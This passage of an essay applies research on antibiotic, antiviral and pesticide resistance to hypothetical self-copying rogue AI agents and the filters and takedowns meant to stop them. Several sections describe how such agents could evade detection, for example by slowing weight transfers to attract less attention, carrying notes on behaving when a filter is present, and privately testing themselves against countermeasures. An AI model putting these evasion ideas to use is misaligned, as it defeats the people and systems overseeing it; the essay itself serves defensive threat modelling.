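The model suits a countermeasure that defenders can tighten gradually and that agents can adapt to by gradually shifting a trait. It assumes that the variance never runs out, and it leaves out agents that learn during their lifetimes and pass on what they learn, which would raise the limit. It is of little use for a patch that closes a weakness completely, because agents can't partly adapt to such a patch. The calculation for a sudden change applies in that case.

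### Experiments with yeast and bacteria

Bell and Gonzalez (2009) tested whether yeast could adapt in time to survive a sudden change by putting hundreds of populations of different sizes into salt concentrations that normally kill yeast. Some populations recovered within 25 generations, but only if they had started above a certain size. Smaller ones tended to contain no resistant cells or to die out by chance. Later work used a robot to track over 2,000 yeast populations for several months, and McGill University reports that their chance of survival through adaptation depended on how severe the change was, how fast it came, and how much salt the yeast had been exposed to before.

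A similar experiment with bacteria gives enough numbers to check the formula. In *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013) exposed small and large populations to the antibiotic streptomycin. After 86 hours, three of the 47 small populations had survived, compared with 25 of the 48 large ones, which were about 7.5 times the size. Given the 6.4% survival rate of the small populations, the formula predicts that 39% of the large ones would survive. In fact 52% did, a reasonable match given that the prediction rests on three survivors. Survival hardly varied across the four doses used, possibly because even the lowest dose stopped the ordinary bacteria and the resistant ones could survive the highest.

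The streptomycin experiment and the first yeast experiment changed conditions all at once. In *Evolutionary rescue from extinction is contingent on a lower rate*, Lindsey, Gallie and colleagues (2013) grew hundreds of *E. coli* populations in an antibiotic and raised its concentration gradually, moderately or rapidly. More populations died out when the concentration rose faster. One reason is that a slow rise leaves more bacteria alive to mutate. The team found another by engineering bacteria to carry individual mutations from the surviving populations. Some of these mutations helped only at low concentrations, but they made possible further mutations that let bacteria survive the highest. According to the University of Washington, bacteria exposed abruptly to the high concentration could not build up resistance in this way and had to rely on single mutations that worked alone.

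The 2017 laboratory study *Adaptive Laboratory Evolution of Antibiotic Resistance Using Different Selection Regimes* found a similar limit. Bacterial lineages died out when the researchers kept raising the antibiotic concentration by 50% or 100% at a time. Their populations often shrank shortly before extinction, which left fewer cells to carry variation into the next step.

Conditions can vary across space as well as over time. In *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) divided a plate 120 centimetres long and 60 wide into bands of increasing antibiotic concentration and put *E. coli* at the drug-free ends. The bacteria spread until they reached a concentration that stopped them, and advanced again only when a mutant could grow in the next band. With the drug trimethoprim, the first band held three times the concentration that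 stops ordinary *E. coli*, and each later band held ten times the concentration of the one before. The bacteria crossed all the bands in ten days and became 10,000 times more resistant. With ciprofloxacin, they took 12 days and became 100,000 times more resistant. In a later experiment with ampicillin, *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* (2024), bacteria also reached the strongest band, within nine days.

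Baym and colleagues then removed most of the steps. When they placed a drug-free band next to one with 3,000 times the concentration of trimethoprim that normally stops the bacteria, or 2,000 times that of ciprofloxacin, no lineage got across. Partly resistant mutants appeared at the border, where the drug had seeped outwards, but they did not advance. Adding a single band of intermediate strength let the bacteria through, although a very strong middle band slowed or stopped them. Partly resistant mutants could multiply in the intermediate band, and as their numbers grew, a second mutation became more likely.

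For a rogue lineage, the middle band might be a hosting company with weak security or a large stock of devices that nobody updates. Agents with a partial solution could multiply there, and some of their copies might complete it. Defenders could accidentally create the same conditions by introducing a strong filter in stages. Introducing the filter all at once removes these intermediate steps, but that helps only when resistance takes several changes. It doesn't help if one rewritten prompt is enough to get past the filter at full strength.

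Some of the most resistant bacteria on the plate were also trapped behind the advancing front, where their relatives had used up the food. When the researchers moved some of them ahead of the front, they grew at concentrations that bacteria at the front could not tolerate. Defenders could not count on agents being trapped in this way, because agents can send copies to any machine they can reach without passing through their neighbours.

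All of this evidence comes from laboratories. Direct evidence of rescue in wild populations is limited, according to *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, a 2025 review. Estimating a probability of extinction takes many populations, and in the field it's hard to tell whether a population recovered because it evolved or because conditions improved.

### Removal that spares some copies

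A filter removes only the agents it recognises, whereas switching off every machine in a building removes agents whatever their traits. This difference can matter more than the number removed. In a hypothetical population of 10,000 agents, five are resistant to a filter. A first sweep removes 90% of the population, and the filter then halves the number of non-resistant survivors in each generation.

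The sweep leaves about 1,000 agents whether or not it removes them at random. If it does, an average of 0.5 of the five resistant agents remain, and the chance of rescue is about 13%. If it uses the same filter and spares all five, the chance is about 65%.

Continued random removal is even more effective because it also slows the resistant variant. A variant that leaves 1.1 copies per generation cannot sustain itself if defenders also remove more than 9% of all agents at random each generation. In the earlier filter example with three copies per survivor, variant B left 1.5 copies per agent and the population recovered. Removing just over a third of the filter's survivors at random each round would have prevented the recovery. But in practice removal is rarely random, because agents can inherit a preference for one hosting company.

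Removing agents without securing their machines can also help the survivors. Uecker and colleagues note that a harsher change gives resistant mutants less time to appear but also removes their competitors, so it can either raise or lower the chance of rescue. If suitable GPU machines are scarce, ordinary agents compete with resistant ones for them. Deleting the ordinary agents leaves vacant machines that a resistant agent can take over, whereas patching or seizing the machines does not.

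A takedown may also miss agents in some places, such as a country whose hosting companies ignore takedown requests. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 agents survive there and their number stays constant. With the numbers used above, they produce a successful resistant variant about once every 500 generations, or about 19 days at 54 minutes per generation, provided that their copies can spread back to the defended machines. Within seven and a half days, they have a 33% chance of starting a recovery, the same as all 10,000 would have during a takedown that halved them every generation. That chance keeps growing for as long as the 100 agents run, whereas a complete takedown ends the risk once the last agent is gone.

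## How quickly have microbes and pests become resistant to drugs and pesticides?

Outside the laboratory, the first report of resistance to a new drug has come from a few months to several decades after the drug's release. In the table, the dates for linezolid come from *Cfr-Mediated Linezolid-Resistance among Methicillin-Resistant Coagulase-Negative Staphylococci from Infections of Humans*, and the others come from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's report *Antibiotic Resistance Threats in the United States, 2019*. Nobody counted the generations in between, so the last column estimates them by assuming that bacteria in and around patients divide one to ten times a day, a range that includes the 6.6 daily divisions in Lenski's flasks.

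| Drug | Released | Resistant bacterium | First identified | Interval | Generations, very roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 1941 | *Staphylococcus aureus* | 1942 | 1 year | 400–4,000 |
| Penicillin | 1941 | *Streptococcus pneumoniae* | 1967 | 26 years | 9,500–95,000 |
| Penicillin | 1941 | *Neisseria gonorrhoeae* | 1976 | 35 years | 13,000–130,000 |
| Vancomycin | 1958 | *Enterococcus faecium* | 1988 | 30 years | 11,000–110,000 |
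| Vancomycin | 1958 | *S. aureus* | 2002 | 44 years | 16,000–160,000 |
| Methicillin | 1960 | *S. aureus* | 1960 | Under a year | Under 4,000 |
| Imipenem | 1985 | *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 1996 | 11 years | 4,000–40,000 |
| Linezolid | 2000 | *S. aureus* | 2001 | 1 year | 400–4,000 |
| Ceftazidime-avibactam | 2015 | *K. pneumoniae* | 2015 | Under a year | Under 4,000 |

Viruses can evolve resistance just as quickly. *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?* (Kennedy and Read, 2017) notes that resistance to influenza drugs emerged within a few years of their approval. Researchers reported HIV with reduced sensitivity to zidovudine, the first HIV drug, in 1989, two years after the drug's approval.

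Pests reproduce much more slowly than microbes, but some have become resistant in a similar number of years. Houseflies resistant to the insecticide DDT had appeared by 1947, within a few years of its first widespread use. In 1996, farmers began planting crops that produce Bt toxins, which are insecticides originally made by a bacterium, and resistant insects appeared in fields about ten years later. Resistance to the weedkiller glyphosate took longer. Glyphosate went on sale in 1974, and the first resistant weed, a ryegrass in Australia, was found in 1996. Ryegrass has one generation a year, so it became resistant within 22 generations at most, whereas *S. aureus* took at least 16,000 to become resistant to vancomycin.

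There is therefore no typical number of generations that one could multiply by 54 minutes or three days to predict when a rogue lineage would get past a filter. Even for penicillin alone, the interval ranged from one to 35 years.

### From first report to loss of control

A first report gives the date when somebody detected resistance. The resistance may have existed long before, and it may take decades more to become common or to make treatment fail for many patients.

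Resistance can exist for years before anyone detects it, as happened with methicillin. Doctors needed the drug because many *S. aureus* bacteria had begun to produce penicillinase, an enzyme that destroys penicillin. According to *Molecular Basis of Non-β-Lactam Antibiotics Resistance in Staphylococcus aureus*, British doctors began using methicillin in 1959 and found resistant bacteria, now known as MRSA, in 1961. (CDC gives 1960 for both events.) But *S. aureus* had acquired the gene responsible, *mecA*, in the mid-1940s, according to *Historic methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus*. *Methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus emerged long before the introduction of methicillin* (Harkins, Pichon and colleagues, 2017) also dates MRSA to well before the drug, and *Emergence of methicillin resistance predates the clinical use of antibiotics* (Larsen, Raisen and colleagues, 2022) dates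 the resistance to before doctors used any antibiotics. MRSA resists most drugs related to penicillin, so penicillin may have favoured it before methicillin existed.

MRSA was common in hospitals for decades and was spreading rapidly outside them by the 1990s. It was detected about 15 years after it originated, and it took roughly another 30 years to spread widely in the community. The table's interval of under a year doesn't measure either of these periods.

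Early resistance to a drug does not always become common quickly. Resistance to both penicillin and linezolid appeared in *S. aureus* after one year. Kennedy and Read report that most *S. aureus* samples from British hospitals were resistant to penicillin six years after its introduction. But *Linezolid Resistance in Staphylococci* (Stefani, Bongiorno and colleagues, 2010) still described linezolid resistance as rare ten years after the drug's approval.

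A drug can fail in one patient and still work for nearly everyone else. Kennedy and Read note that every drug and vaccine they compared continued to bring large public health benefits after resistance first appeared. Even when resistance is common, it does not have to keep getting worse. CDC estimates that resistant bacteria and fungi cause at least 2.8 million infections and 35,900 deaths a year in the United States, but also reports that resistant infections in hospitals fell by 27% between 2012 and 2017.

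Detection depends on having a test and using it on enough samples. Ceftazidime-avibactam combines an antibiotic with a substance that blocks an enzyme bacteria use to destroy the antibiotic. In February 2015, before the combination was widely available, doctors in Los Angeles found *K. pneumoniae* resistant to it in a patient who had never received it. *First Report of Ceftazidime-Avibactam Resistance in a KPC-3-Expressing Klebsiella pneumoniae Isolate* (Humphries, Yang and colleagues, 2015) describes three types of *K. pneumoniae* from this patient, only one of them resistant. At the time, US laboratories had no approved test for this resistance, and those that used a research version had to agree not to release the results for patient care.

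In an earlier survey of 120 bacteria with the same kind of enzyme, the drug had worked against at least 90% of them. But if one bacterium in a thousand carried a resistant variant, a survey of that size would have only an 11% chance of finding one. Testing a new filter on 120 captured rogue agents could miss rare resistant variants in the same way. In the earlier takedown example with a 10% decline per generation, existing variants at that frequency mattered as much as new ones.

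### Is resistance appearing faster?

In *Is antimicrobial resistance evolution accelerating?*, Witzany, Bonhoeffer and Rolff (2020) compared the year each drug was introduced with how long resistance took to appear, using widely cited dates for 18 antibiotics and 15 antifungals, including crop fungicides. In both groups, resistance appeared sooner for newer products. The year of introduction accounted for 29% of the variation in time to resistance for antibiotics and 60% for antifungals.

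They then tried to trace each date to its original report. They could not verify a source for many of the antibiotic dates, so they concluded that they could not tell from the available data whether resistance to antibiotics is speeding up. They could trace most of the antifungal dates. After they removed the rest, the trend was weaker but still statistically significant, and the year of introduction accounted for 40% of the variation.

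Witzany and colleagues offer three possible explanations, which could all be true. One is that people now use more of these products. That would explain the trend only if they used the newest ones most, but doctors hold some new antibiotics in reserve. Another is that surveillance has improved. If resistance to older drugs went unnoticed for longer, those drugs would only appear to have lasted longer. This might explain the whole trend, which the researchers would find reassuring.

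The third explanation is that resistance really does evolve faster now. Many new drugs are variations on older ones, so microbes that survived an older drug may already have some protection against its successor. Farming can add to this because farmers and doctors both use azoles, a class of antifungals. CDC notes that in 2018 doctors reported a mould resistant to these drugs in three patients, and that the resistant mould also grew in US crop fields treated with similar fungicides. Similarly, rogue agents that evaded an old filter could already have some ability to evade a new one that relied on the same signals.

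Data like those of Witzany and colleagues are also biased in a way they do not discuss, because a recently introduced drug can appear only if resistance came quickly. Suppose resistance always appeared at a random time between zero and 40 years after a drug's release, with no trend. Someone looking back from 2015 would find an average of 20 years for drugs released in 1950 but only about five for drugs released in 2005, because cases that took more than ten years would not have appeared yet.

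The dates in CDC's full table, which covers 12 drugs or drug classes, fit this pattern. Resistance to each of the three drugs released after 2000 appeared within three years. But it also appeared that fast for penicillin and methicillin, two of the four oldest drugs. The other two, vancomycin and amphotericin B, took 30 and 57 years. The recent drugs include no slow cases, but a report published in 2019 could not have shown an interval of more than 18 years for a drug released in 2001.

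### Why the intervals differ so much

Some resistance takes only one mutation. *Analyses of a Ceftazidime-Avibactam-Resistant Citrobacter freundii Isolate Carrying blaKPC-2* describes how replacing a single amino acid in an enzyme called KPC makes bacteria resistant to ceftazidime-avibactam. In three patients, mutations in the gene for this enzyme led to resistance after 10 to 19 days of treatment. Most bacteria with the amino acid change become vulnerable again to meropenem, an older drug that the enzyme normally destroys. Similarly, a filter that defenders had retired might catch AI agents that had escaped its replacement.

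Linezolid resistance builds up more gradually. Bacteria have several copies of the gene for the drug's target, and Stefani and colleagues report that the level of resistance depends on how many copies have mutated. *Genomic Insights Into Last-Line Antimicrobial Resistance in Multidrug-Resistant Staphylococcus and Vancomycin-Resistant Enterococcus* notes that early research predicted such resistance would be rare, and for some time it was. But staphylococci can also acquire *cfr*, a gene that protects them from linezolid without any of these mutations and can pass between bacteria.

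Acquiring ready-made genes matters most when resistance would otherwise take many steps. Vancomycin resistance in enterococci depends on several genes that together rebuild the drug's target, and a few random mutations are very unlikely to produce them. Once enterococci carried these genes on plasmids (rings of DNA that can move between cells), other bacteria could acquire the whole set at once. *S. aureus* did so within 14 years, after 30 years with no reports of the resistance in either group.

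*S. aureus* probably got *mecA* from a related species too, and recent studies cited in *Historic methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus* suggest that it did so several times independently. Because a bacterium can pick up this kind of resistance in one event, the number of generations since a drug's release is a poor guide to when resistance will appear. Rogue agents that shared code or notes across lineages could also gain adaptations in a single step.

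Population size also varies enormously. Luria and Delbrück's cultures each had about 240 million bacteria and produced about one resistance mutation. A Kimwolf-sized botnet of 133,000 agents would produce as many useful changes only if they were about 1,800 times as common per copy, or roughly one in 166,000. Useful changes would easily exceed that rate if they are anywhere near as common as useful rewrites were in the prompt market.

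Heavier use of a drug gives resistant microbes an advantage in more places. Witzany and colleagues regard the link between use and resistance as well established. CDC estimates that US doctors' offices and emergency departments prescribe 47 million unnecessary antibiotic courses a year, about 30% of the total. These courses favour resistant bacteria without helping the patient. A filter that defenders use everywhere would likewise favour resistant agents everywhere, but using it in fewer places would let more ordinary agents survive.

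### Drugs and vaccines that have lasted

Penicillin is still the standard treatment for syphilis and strep throat more than 80 years after its introduction. Group A streptococcus, the bacterium that causes strep throat, has been heavily exposed to penicillin over that time. Some strains have become resistant to another antibiotic, erythromycin, and CDC lists them among its concerns. But the bacterium has not acquired a penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, as *S. aureus* did. Decades of heavy use therefore need not produce resistance, but biologists have not settled why it didn't in this case, so defenders cannot yet learn from it how to get the same result.

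Most human vaccines have kept working for decades. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, and no strain emerged that could spread between vaccinated people. Kennedy and Read attribute this to two features that most vaccines have and most drugs lack.

Timing is one reason microbes evolve resistance to drugs more readily than to vaccines. An infection usually starts with few microbes, which multiply into vast numbers before the patient feels ill and takes a drug. By then resistant mutants have had time to arise, and the microbes may already be spreading to other people. A vaccinated person's immune system attacks while the population is still small. In experiments that Kennedy and Read cite, vaccination cut the peak number of tuberculosis bacteria in rodents by a factor of 100 to 100,000 and the peak amount of measles virus in monkeys by a factor of at least 1,000.

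A drug's effect can depend on when people take it. HIV routinely becomes resistant to zidovudine when patients take it alone for an established infection. When health workers took zidovudine just after possible exposure, it cut their risk of infection fivefold. Early treatment can still help resistance spread if resistant microbes are already circulating.

Vaccines also tend to have more targets than drugs. A drug often blocks one step in one chemical process, whereas a vaccine trains the immune system to recognise many parts of a microbe. After a tetanus booster, a healthy person has about 100 different antibodies against the tetanus toxin, and the set differs from person to person. A mutant would have to escape many of these antibodies at once, and an escape that worked in one person might fail in the next.

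Suppose an infection contains ten billion bacteria, and resistance to each of two treatments arises by mutation once per 300 million divisions, the rate that Luria and Delbrück found for resistance to a virus. About 33 bacteria would resist each treatment. If no single change protects against both, the chance that even one bacterium resists both would be about one in nine million. Combination therapy for HIV relies on this principle.

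Vaccines might also have lasted because people have only managed to make them for microbes that change little. Kennedy and Read acknowledge that this bias is possible, and HIV, hepatitis C and malaria, which vary greatly, have been very hard to vaccinate against. But measles virus readily escapes a single type of antibody in the laboratory, even though it has not escaped the vaccine. This suggests that the virus can change, and that the number of targets on it that antibodies attack matters.

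The vaccines that did meet resistance generally lacked one or both of these features. Vaccines against Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens, prevented illness but let the virus multiply and spread, and the virus evolved resistance to two generations of them. The hepatitis B vaccine stops infection in most people, but almost all of its protection depends on recognising one small structure of nine amino acids. Shortly after its introduction, researchers found mutants that could escape it. The newer whooping cough vaccines contain fewer targets than the whole-cell vaccines they replaced, and they may not prevent transmission. After the switch, strains without one of those targets, a protein called pertactin, became more common in several countries at the same time.

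A single change can defeat a defence with many targets if they all depend on the same thing. Four lineages of *Yersinia ruckeri*, a bacterium that infects farmed salmon and trout, separately escaped vaccination, each through a single mutation that stopped it making flagella (the tails it swims with) and releasing an enzyme. Similarly, one change in behaviour could get rogue agents past five different filters if all five looked for the same pattern of network traffic. To get the benefit that vaccines have, defenders would need checks that no single change can defeat, and to have them in place before the agents arrived.

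Defenders may be able to find such weaknesses before a defence goes into general use. Kennedy and Read (2020), in *Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials*, argued that samples already being collected in vaccine trials could show how likely the virus was to undermine each vaccine. Defenders could similarly study the few agents that get through a small trial of a new filter and check whether their copies get through too.

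## What has slowed the evolution of resistance?

A mutation that protects a microbe from a drug often slows its growth when the drug is absent. Many antibiotics work by attaching to something the cell needs, such as the ribosome, which builds its proteins. A mutation that changes the ribosome's shape can keep the drug from attaching, but the altered ribosome may also work less well. Biologists call the lost growth the fitness cost of resistance. If the loss is large enough, people might get rid of resistance by using the drug less.

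To measure how much resistance slows bacterial growth, researchers run competitions like those in Lenski's experiment, between a resistant strain and an otherwise identical one, with no drug present. Melnyk, Wong and Kassen collected such measurements for 179 mutations, covering eight species and 16 antibiotics, in *The fitness costs of antibiotic resistance mutations* (2014). The average fitness was 0.88, meaning the resistant strain doubles 8.8 times while the other doubles ten times. If 99% of a population were resistant when the drug disappeared, their share would fall to 1% in about 110 generations at that fitness. At a fitness of 0.99, it would take more than 1,300.

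The effect of resistance mutations on fitness varied a great deal. Mutations that gave stronger resistance tended to reduce fitness more, although the level of resistance accounted for only 23% of the variation in fitness. Bacteria with mutations against trimethoprim grew better on average than bacteria without them, even without the drug. Vogwill and MacLean (2014), in *The genetic basis of the fitness costs of antimicrobial resistance*, found that mutations in a bacterium's own chromosome reduce fitness more on average than resistance acquired on a plasmid, and that plasmids reduce fitness more when they protect against more drugs.

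Resistant bacteria can also regain some or all of their lost growth through a further mutation elsewhere in the genome, while staying resistant. This is called compensatory evolution. For example, tuberculosis bacteria that resist the drug rifampicin through a change in one gene often have mutations in two related genes that probably make up for the damage. *Insights into durability against resistance from the antibiotic nitrofurantoin* describes experiments in which resistance lowered fitness by up to 10% and compensatory changes reduced the loss. According to Melnyk and colleagues, such changes can arise within a few generations. They think resistance is more likely to persist after drug use stops because of compensation than because the original mutations never reduced fitness.

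### Using less of a drug

In the early 1990s, group A streptococci in Finland were becoming resistant to erythromycin, one of the macrolide antibiotics. National guidelines then recommended that doctors prescribe fewer macrolides to outpatients. Use fell by just over 40% between 1991 and 1992 and stayed low. *The effect of changes in the consumption of macrolide antibiotics on erythromycin resistance* (Seppälä, Klaukka and colleagues, 1997) found that resistance fell from 16.5% in 1992 to 8.6% in 1996, based on over 39,000 samples.

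The odds of a sample being resistant therefore fell by about 17% a year. If resistant strains had been 12% less fit per generation, resistance would have disappeared much faster. The decline was probably slow partly because many patients still took macrolides, which favour resistant strains.

A much larger cut had a smaller effect in Kronoberg County, Sweden, where a two-year voluntary restriction reduced use of drugs containing trimethoprim by 85%. Sundqvist and colleagues (2010) studied the restriction in *Little evidence for reversibility of trimethoprim resistance after a drastic reduction in trimethoprim use*. According to Pennings (2026), in *Drug resistance reversal*, resistance in *E. coli* decreased slightly there and increased slightly in a neighbouring county that had made no such cut. One Health Trust (2010) reports that the study found no detectable fitness cost of resistance.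 This agrees with Melnyk and colleagues' result for trimethoprim, although resistant *E. coli* in patients usually carry whole resistance genes from other bacteria instead of the mutations Melnyk and colleagues analysed.

The table compares these two cases with four others. The figures for sulfonamides come from the review *Antibiotic consumption and resistance of gram-negative pathogens (collateral damage)*, and those for piperaquine, avoparcin and colistin come from Pennings.

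| Drug and microbe | Change in use | Resistance before and after | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piperaquine, malaria parasites in Vietnam | Replaced as the main drug | Over 80% to near 0% | 1.5 years |
| Avoparcin, *Enterococcus faecium* in Danish chickens | Ban on farms | About 75% to 20% | 2 years |
| Colistin, *E. coli* in Chinese pigs | Ban on farms | Nearly 50% to under 5% | 3 years |
| Macrolides, group A streptococci in Finland | Over 40% less | 16.5% to 8.6% | 4 years |
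| Trimethoprim, *E. coli* in Kronoberg | 85% less | Slight decrease | 2 years |
| Sulfonamides, *E. coli* in London | 97% less across the UK | 39.2% to 45.8% | 8 years |

Pennings set out to collect successes and warns that researchers may not publish, or even notice, the failures. She lists several reasons why resistance might not decline. It may not reduce a microbe's fitness, or compensatory evolution may have restored the lost fitness. People may still use the drug informally or on farms. Resistant microbes may keep arriving from places where people use it. The resistance gene may also sit on the same plasmid as genes that other drugs select for.

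### Would concealment slow a rogue agent's growth?

Retiring a filter used against a rogue AI lineage is equivalent to stopping a drug. If the agents that evade the filter grow more slowly than the others, they will become rare once it is gone, and defenders can use it again. If they grow 12% more slowly, their share of the population would fall from 99% to 1% in four days at 54 minutes per generation, or in 11 months at three days per generation.

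Some kinds of concealment would probably slow an agent down. Suppose it normally spends 15 of its 54 minutes sending its weights to a new machine, but slows the transfer to a quarter of the speed to attract less attention. Each generation then lasts 99 minutes, so its population doubles only 5.5 times while a less careful lineage doubles ten times. That slows growth far more than the average resistance mutation does. But much of the delay is waiting, and an agent that did other useful work during the transfer would recover some of the loss without becoming easier to detect. This would be compensatory evolution, and it might require only a change to the agent's instructions.

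Other kinds of resistance would be almost no burden to an agent. It could carry a few lines of notes on how to behave when a certain filter is present, and ignore them the rest of the time. Exact copying would preserve the notes for as long as the lineage lasted. Reintroducing an old filter against such agents would probably be about as ineffective as returning to sulfonamides in London.

Resistance would be more likely to keep slowing a lineage's growth if the defence targeted something that growth requires. If a hosting company investigated every account that used more than a certain amount of GPU time, an agent could stay below the limit only by doing less computing on each account. It could open more accounts, but each would take time and money.

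### Several treatments at once

Suppose one copy in 100,000 can survive each of three treatments, and the three kinds of resistance arise independently. The share of copies that can survive all three is then

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/10^15

or one in a million billion. In a rogue lineage of 133,000 agents, the number that could run on a botnet the size of Kimwolf, there is a 74% chance that at least one agent can survive any given countermeasure. If defenders use three countermeasures one after another, and the survivors grow back to 133,000 each time, the lineage has a 40% chance of getting through all of them. If defenders use all three at once, its chance is about one in 7.5 billion. An agent that can survive only one of the measures gains nothing from it, because the other two will remove it.

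HIV treatment shows how much the choice of drugs matters. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, doctors treated patients with one, two or even three drugs, all from a single class called NRTIs. Pennings reports that resistance evolved quickly in almost every case. From the mid-1990s, doctors combined NRTIs with a drug from one of two new classes. Resistance then became much less common within patients, and in countries such as Germany it also declined among the newly infected. Three drugs from the same class evidently did not provide three independent barriers to resistance. The new combinations also reduce the supply of mutations. Day and Read (2016), in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, note that these combinations can apparently stop HIV from replicating altogether in patients who take them reliably.

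Treating tuberculosis also requires several drugs, which patients must take for months, and interrupted treatment lets resistance evolve. In the early 1990s, nearly 20% of tuberculosis cases in New York City were resistant to multiple drugs. The city expanded a programme in which health workers watched patients take every dose, from fewer than 50 patients in 1983 to more than 1,200 in 1994. Cases fell, and resistant cases fell faster than the rest. The city also improved infection control in its hospitals and main jail and reduced the number of people in large shelters, so supervised treatment was only part of the reason for the decline.

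The multiplication doesn't apply if one trait protects against all three countermeasures. If one agent in ten million has such a trait, the lineage of 133,000 has a 1.3% chance of containing one of those agents, about 100 million times the figure for independent resistance. Blackgrass, a weed, may have evolved this kind of broad protection. *Evolution of generalist resistance to herbicide mixtures reveals a trade-off in resistance management* found that where farmers had used more herbicide mixtures, the weed had less specialist resistance, which comes from changes to one herbicide's target. But the study suggests that mixtures favour generalist resistance, which does not depend on any single target.

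Another problem arises when only one of several defences is present. Doctors once gave mothers a single dose of the HIV drug nevirapine to protect their babies from infection. The drug stayed in the body for weeks with no other drug present, and resistant virus often spread during that time. According to Pennings, if women started a combination containing a related drug within six months, it was likely to fail because of resistance. Women who started later did no worse than expected, because the resistant virus had become rare again. Similarly, if a hosting company ran only one of three filters, agents that could survive that filter would multiply there. Other companies would then face a large population that had already overcome one of their three defences.

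Defenders could test whether two countermeasures are independent by taking agents that survived one and exposing them to the other. Suppose one agent in 100,000 survives each measure alone. If one in 100,000 of the first measure's survivors also survives the second, resistance to the first doesn't help against the second, and one agent in ten billion can survive both. If one survivor in ten gets through, one agent in a million can survive both, and the second measure adds little.

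Even independent measures would be weaker against agents that rewrite themselves well. If one new copy in 100 can defeat each measure, one in a million can defeat all three, and a lineage of 133,000 has a 12% chance of containing such a copy. More seriously, an agent, unlike bacteria, might be able to practise. If it can test itself privately against each measure, it needs about 100 attempts for each, or 300 in total, instead of a million. Bacteria cannot adapt to one drug at a time in a patient who reliably takes all three. Defenders would get the full benefit of combining measures only if agents could not obtain any of them, which rules out filters that anyone can buy or download.

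### Refuges and high doses

Farmers who grow Bt crops, which produce their own insecticide, can slow resistance by planting a refuge of crops without the toxin nearby so that susceptible insects survive. This strategy relies on insects having two copies of each gene, one from each parent.

Suppose one in 1,000 copies of a gene is the resistant version. About one insect in 500 then has a single resistant copy, and only one in a million has two. A high dose of toxin kills insects with one resistant copy or none, so only those with two survive. If ten million insects all feed on the Bt crop, about ten survive. They can mate only with each other, so all their offspring are fully resistant.

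Now suppose a tenth of the insects feed in a refuge. Nine resistant insects survive on the crop, and a million mostly susceptible ones survive in the refuge. The nine will almost certainly mate with susceptible partners, so their offspring will each have one resistant copy, too few to survive on the crop. The share of resistant copies rises by less than 1% in that generation.

This result depends on the dose. If half the insects with one resistant copy survived on the crop, about 9,000 of them would join the mating population. The share of resistant copies would then rise more than fivefold in one generation, even with the refuge.

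*Heterogeneity of selection and the evolution of resistance* (REX Consortium, 2013), a review by a group of French researchers, reports that most pests targeted by Bt toxins had not yet become resistant. In the United States, the pink bollworm, which attacks cotton, and the European corn borer, which attacks maize, had been declining from year to year. Releases of sterile moths had also helped suppress resistance in the pink bollworm, since a rare resistant moth that mates with a sterile one leaves no offspring. These declines do not show how much refuges contributed, and other pests had already become resistant to Bt crops in the field.

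Refuges would not dilute resistance among self-copying agents, because each exact copy has only one parent. A resistant agent would pass on all its files, so all its copies would be resistant however many susceptible agents ran nearby. Even if agents combined their notes, a resistant agent would have no reason to discard what protected it. Keeping susceptible agents running would therefore leave defenders with more agents to deal with, without the benefit that farmers get when pests interbreed.

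High doses work partly because one copy of a resistance gene isn't enough to survive them, and agents have no equivalent of that either. A strong filter could still stop agents with only a partial solution, just as the largest jumps in concentration on Baym and colleagues' antibiotic plate stopped partly resistant bacteria.

### Hitting hard or holding back

Doctors have traditionally fought resistance with high doses, reasoning that microbes killed quickly have little time to mutate. Day and Read argue that this can backfire. Ordinary microbes compete with resistant ones for resources and provoke an immune response that holds both back. When a drug removes the ordinary microbes, any resistant ones can multiply freely, an effect biologists call competitive release.

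In their model, the probability that resistance emerges is

1 − e^(−(D + S))

where D is the risk from resistant microbes that arise during treatment and S is the risk from those already present. If *n* resistant microbes are present at the start, and each has a chance π of founding a lasting population, then S = −*n* ln(1 − π). A higher dose means fewer new mutants, which lowers D. But it also removes competitors, which increases π for old and new mutants alike.

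The risk of resistance is usually highest at intermediate doses, so the best dose is either the lowest that treats the patient effectively or the highest the patient can tolerate. Day and Read simulated an infection under two assumptions that differed only in how strongly the drug affected the resistant strain. The highest tolerable dose prevented resistance best if it also suppressed that strain; otherwise, the low dose was better. In the latter case, high doses led to fewer but very large outbreaks of resistant microbes.

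An earlier model by Ankomah and Levin favoured high doses, but it counted resistance as having emerged once a single resistant microbe appeared. Day and Read counted only resistant populations large enough to cause symptoms or infect someone else. Many experiments support their prediction that intermediate doses carry the most risk, and individual studies have found advantages for both high and low doses. In *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent When Resistance to It Threatens the Patient*, Hansen, Woods and Read (2017) calculate that containing an infection or tumour, rather than trying to eliminate it, can sometimes more than double the time until treatment fails. This can be true even when resistance does not reduce fitness.

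The same conflict could arise among rogue agents if suitable machines were scarce. In a hypothetical case, 995 of 1,000 machines run ordinary agents and five run resistant ones. While the machines are full, each resistant agent might have a 1% chance of founding a lasting line. If a takedown deleted the ordinary agents and left their machines open, that chance might rise to 40%. The chance that at least one of the five succeeds would then rise from 5% to 92%.

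Holding back is still harder to justify against agents than against microbes. In Day and Read's simulated infection, the immune system can clear whatever the drug leaves behind, but nothing comparable would remove agents left running. Those agents could go on attacking other systems and might rewrite themselves. They would also restrain resistant agents only while the two groups competed for the same machines.

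Defenders can avoid the conflict by patching or seizing machines as they delete the agents, whereas a doctor cannot remove the resources that microbes live on. Defenders can do this much more easily in a data centre than with millions of TV boxes in private homes, so Day and Read's warning would apply more strongly to the TV boxes.

### Mixtures, rotations and mosaics

People with two or more drugs or pesticides can use them together (a mixture), alternate them on a schedule (a rotation), use different ones in different places (a mosaic), or use one until it fails and then switch to the next. The REX Consortium found 29 modelling studies and 17 experiments that compared how well at least two of these strategies delayed resistance.

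| Comparison | Models | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture against switching after failure | Better in 11 of 14, depends on conditions in 3 | Better in 8 of 10, equal in 2 |
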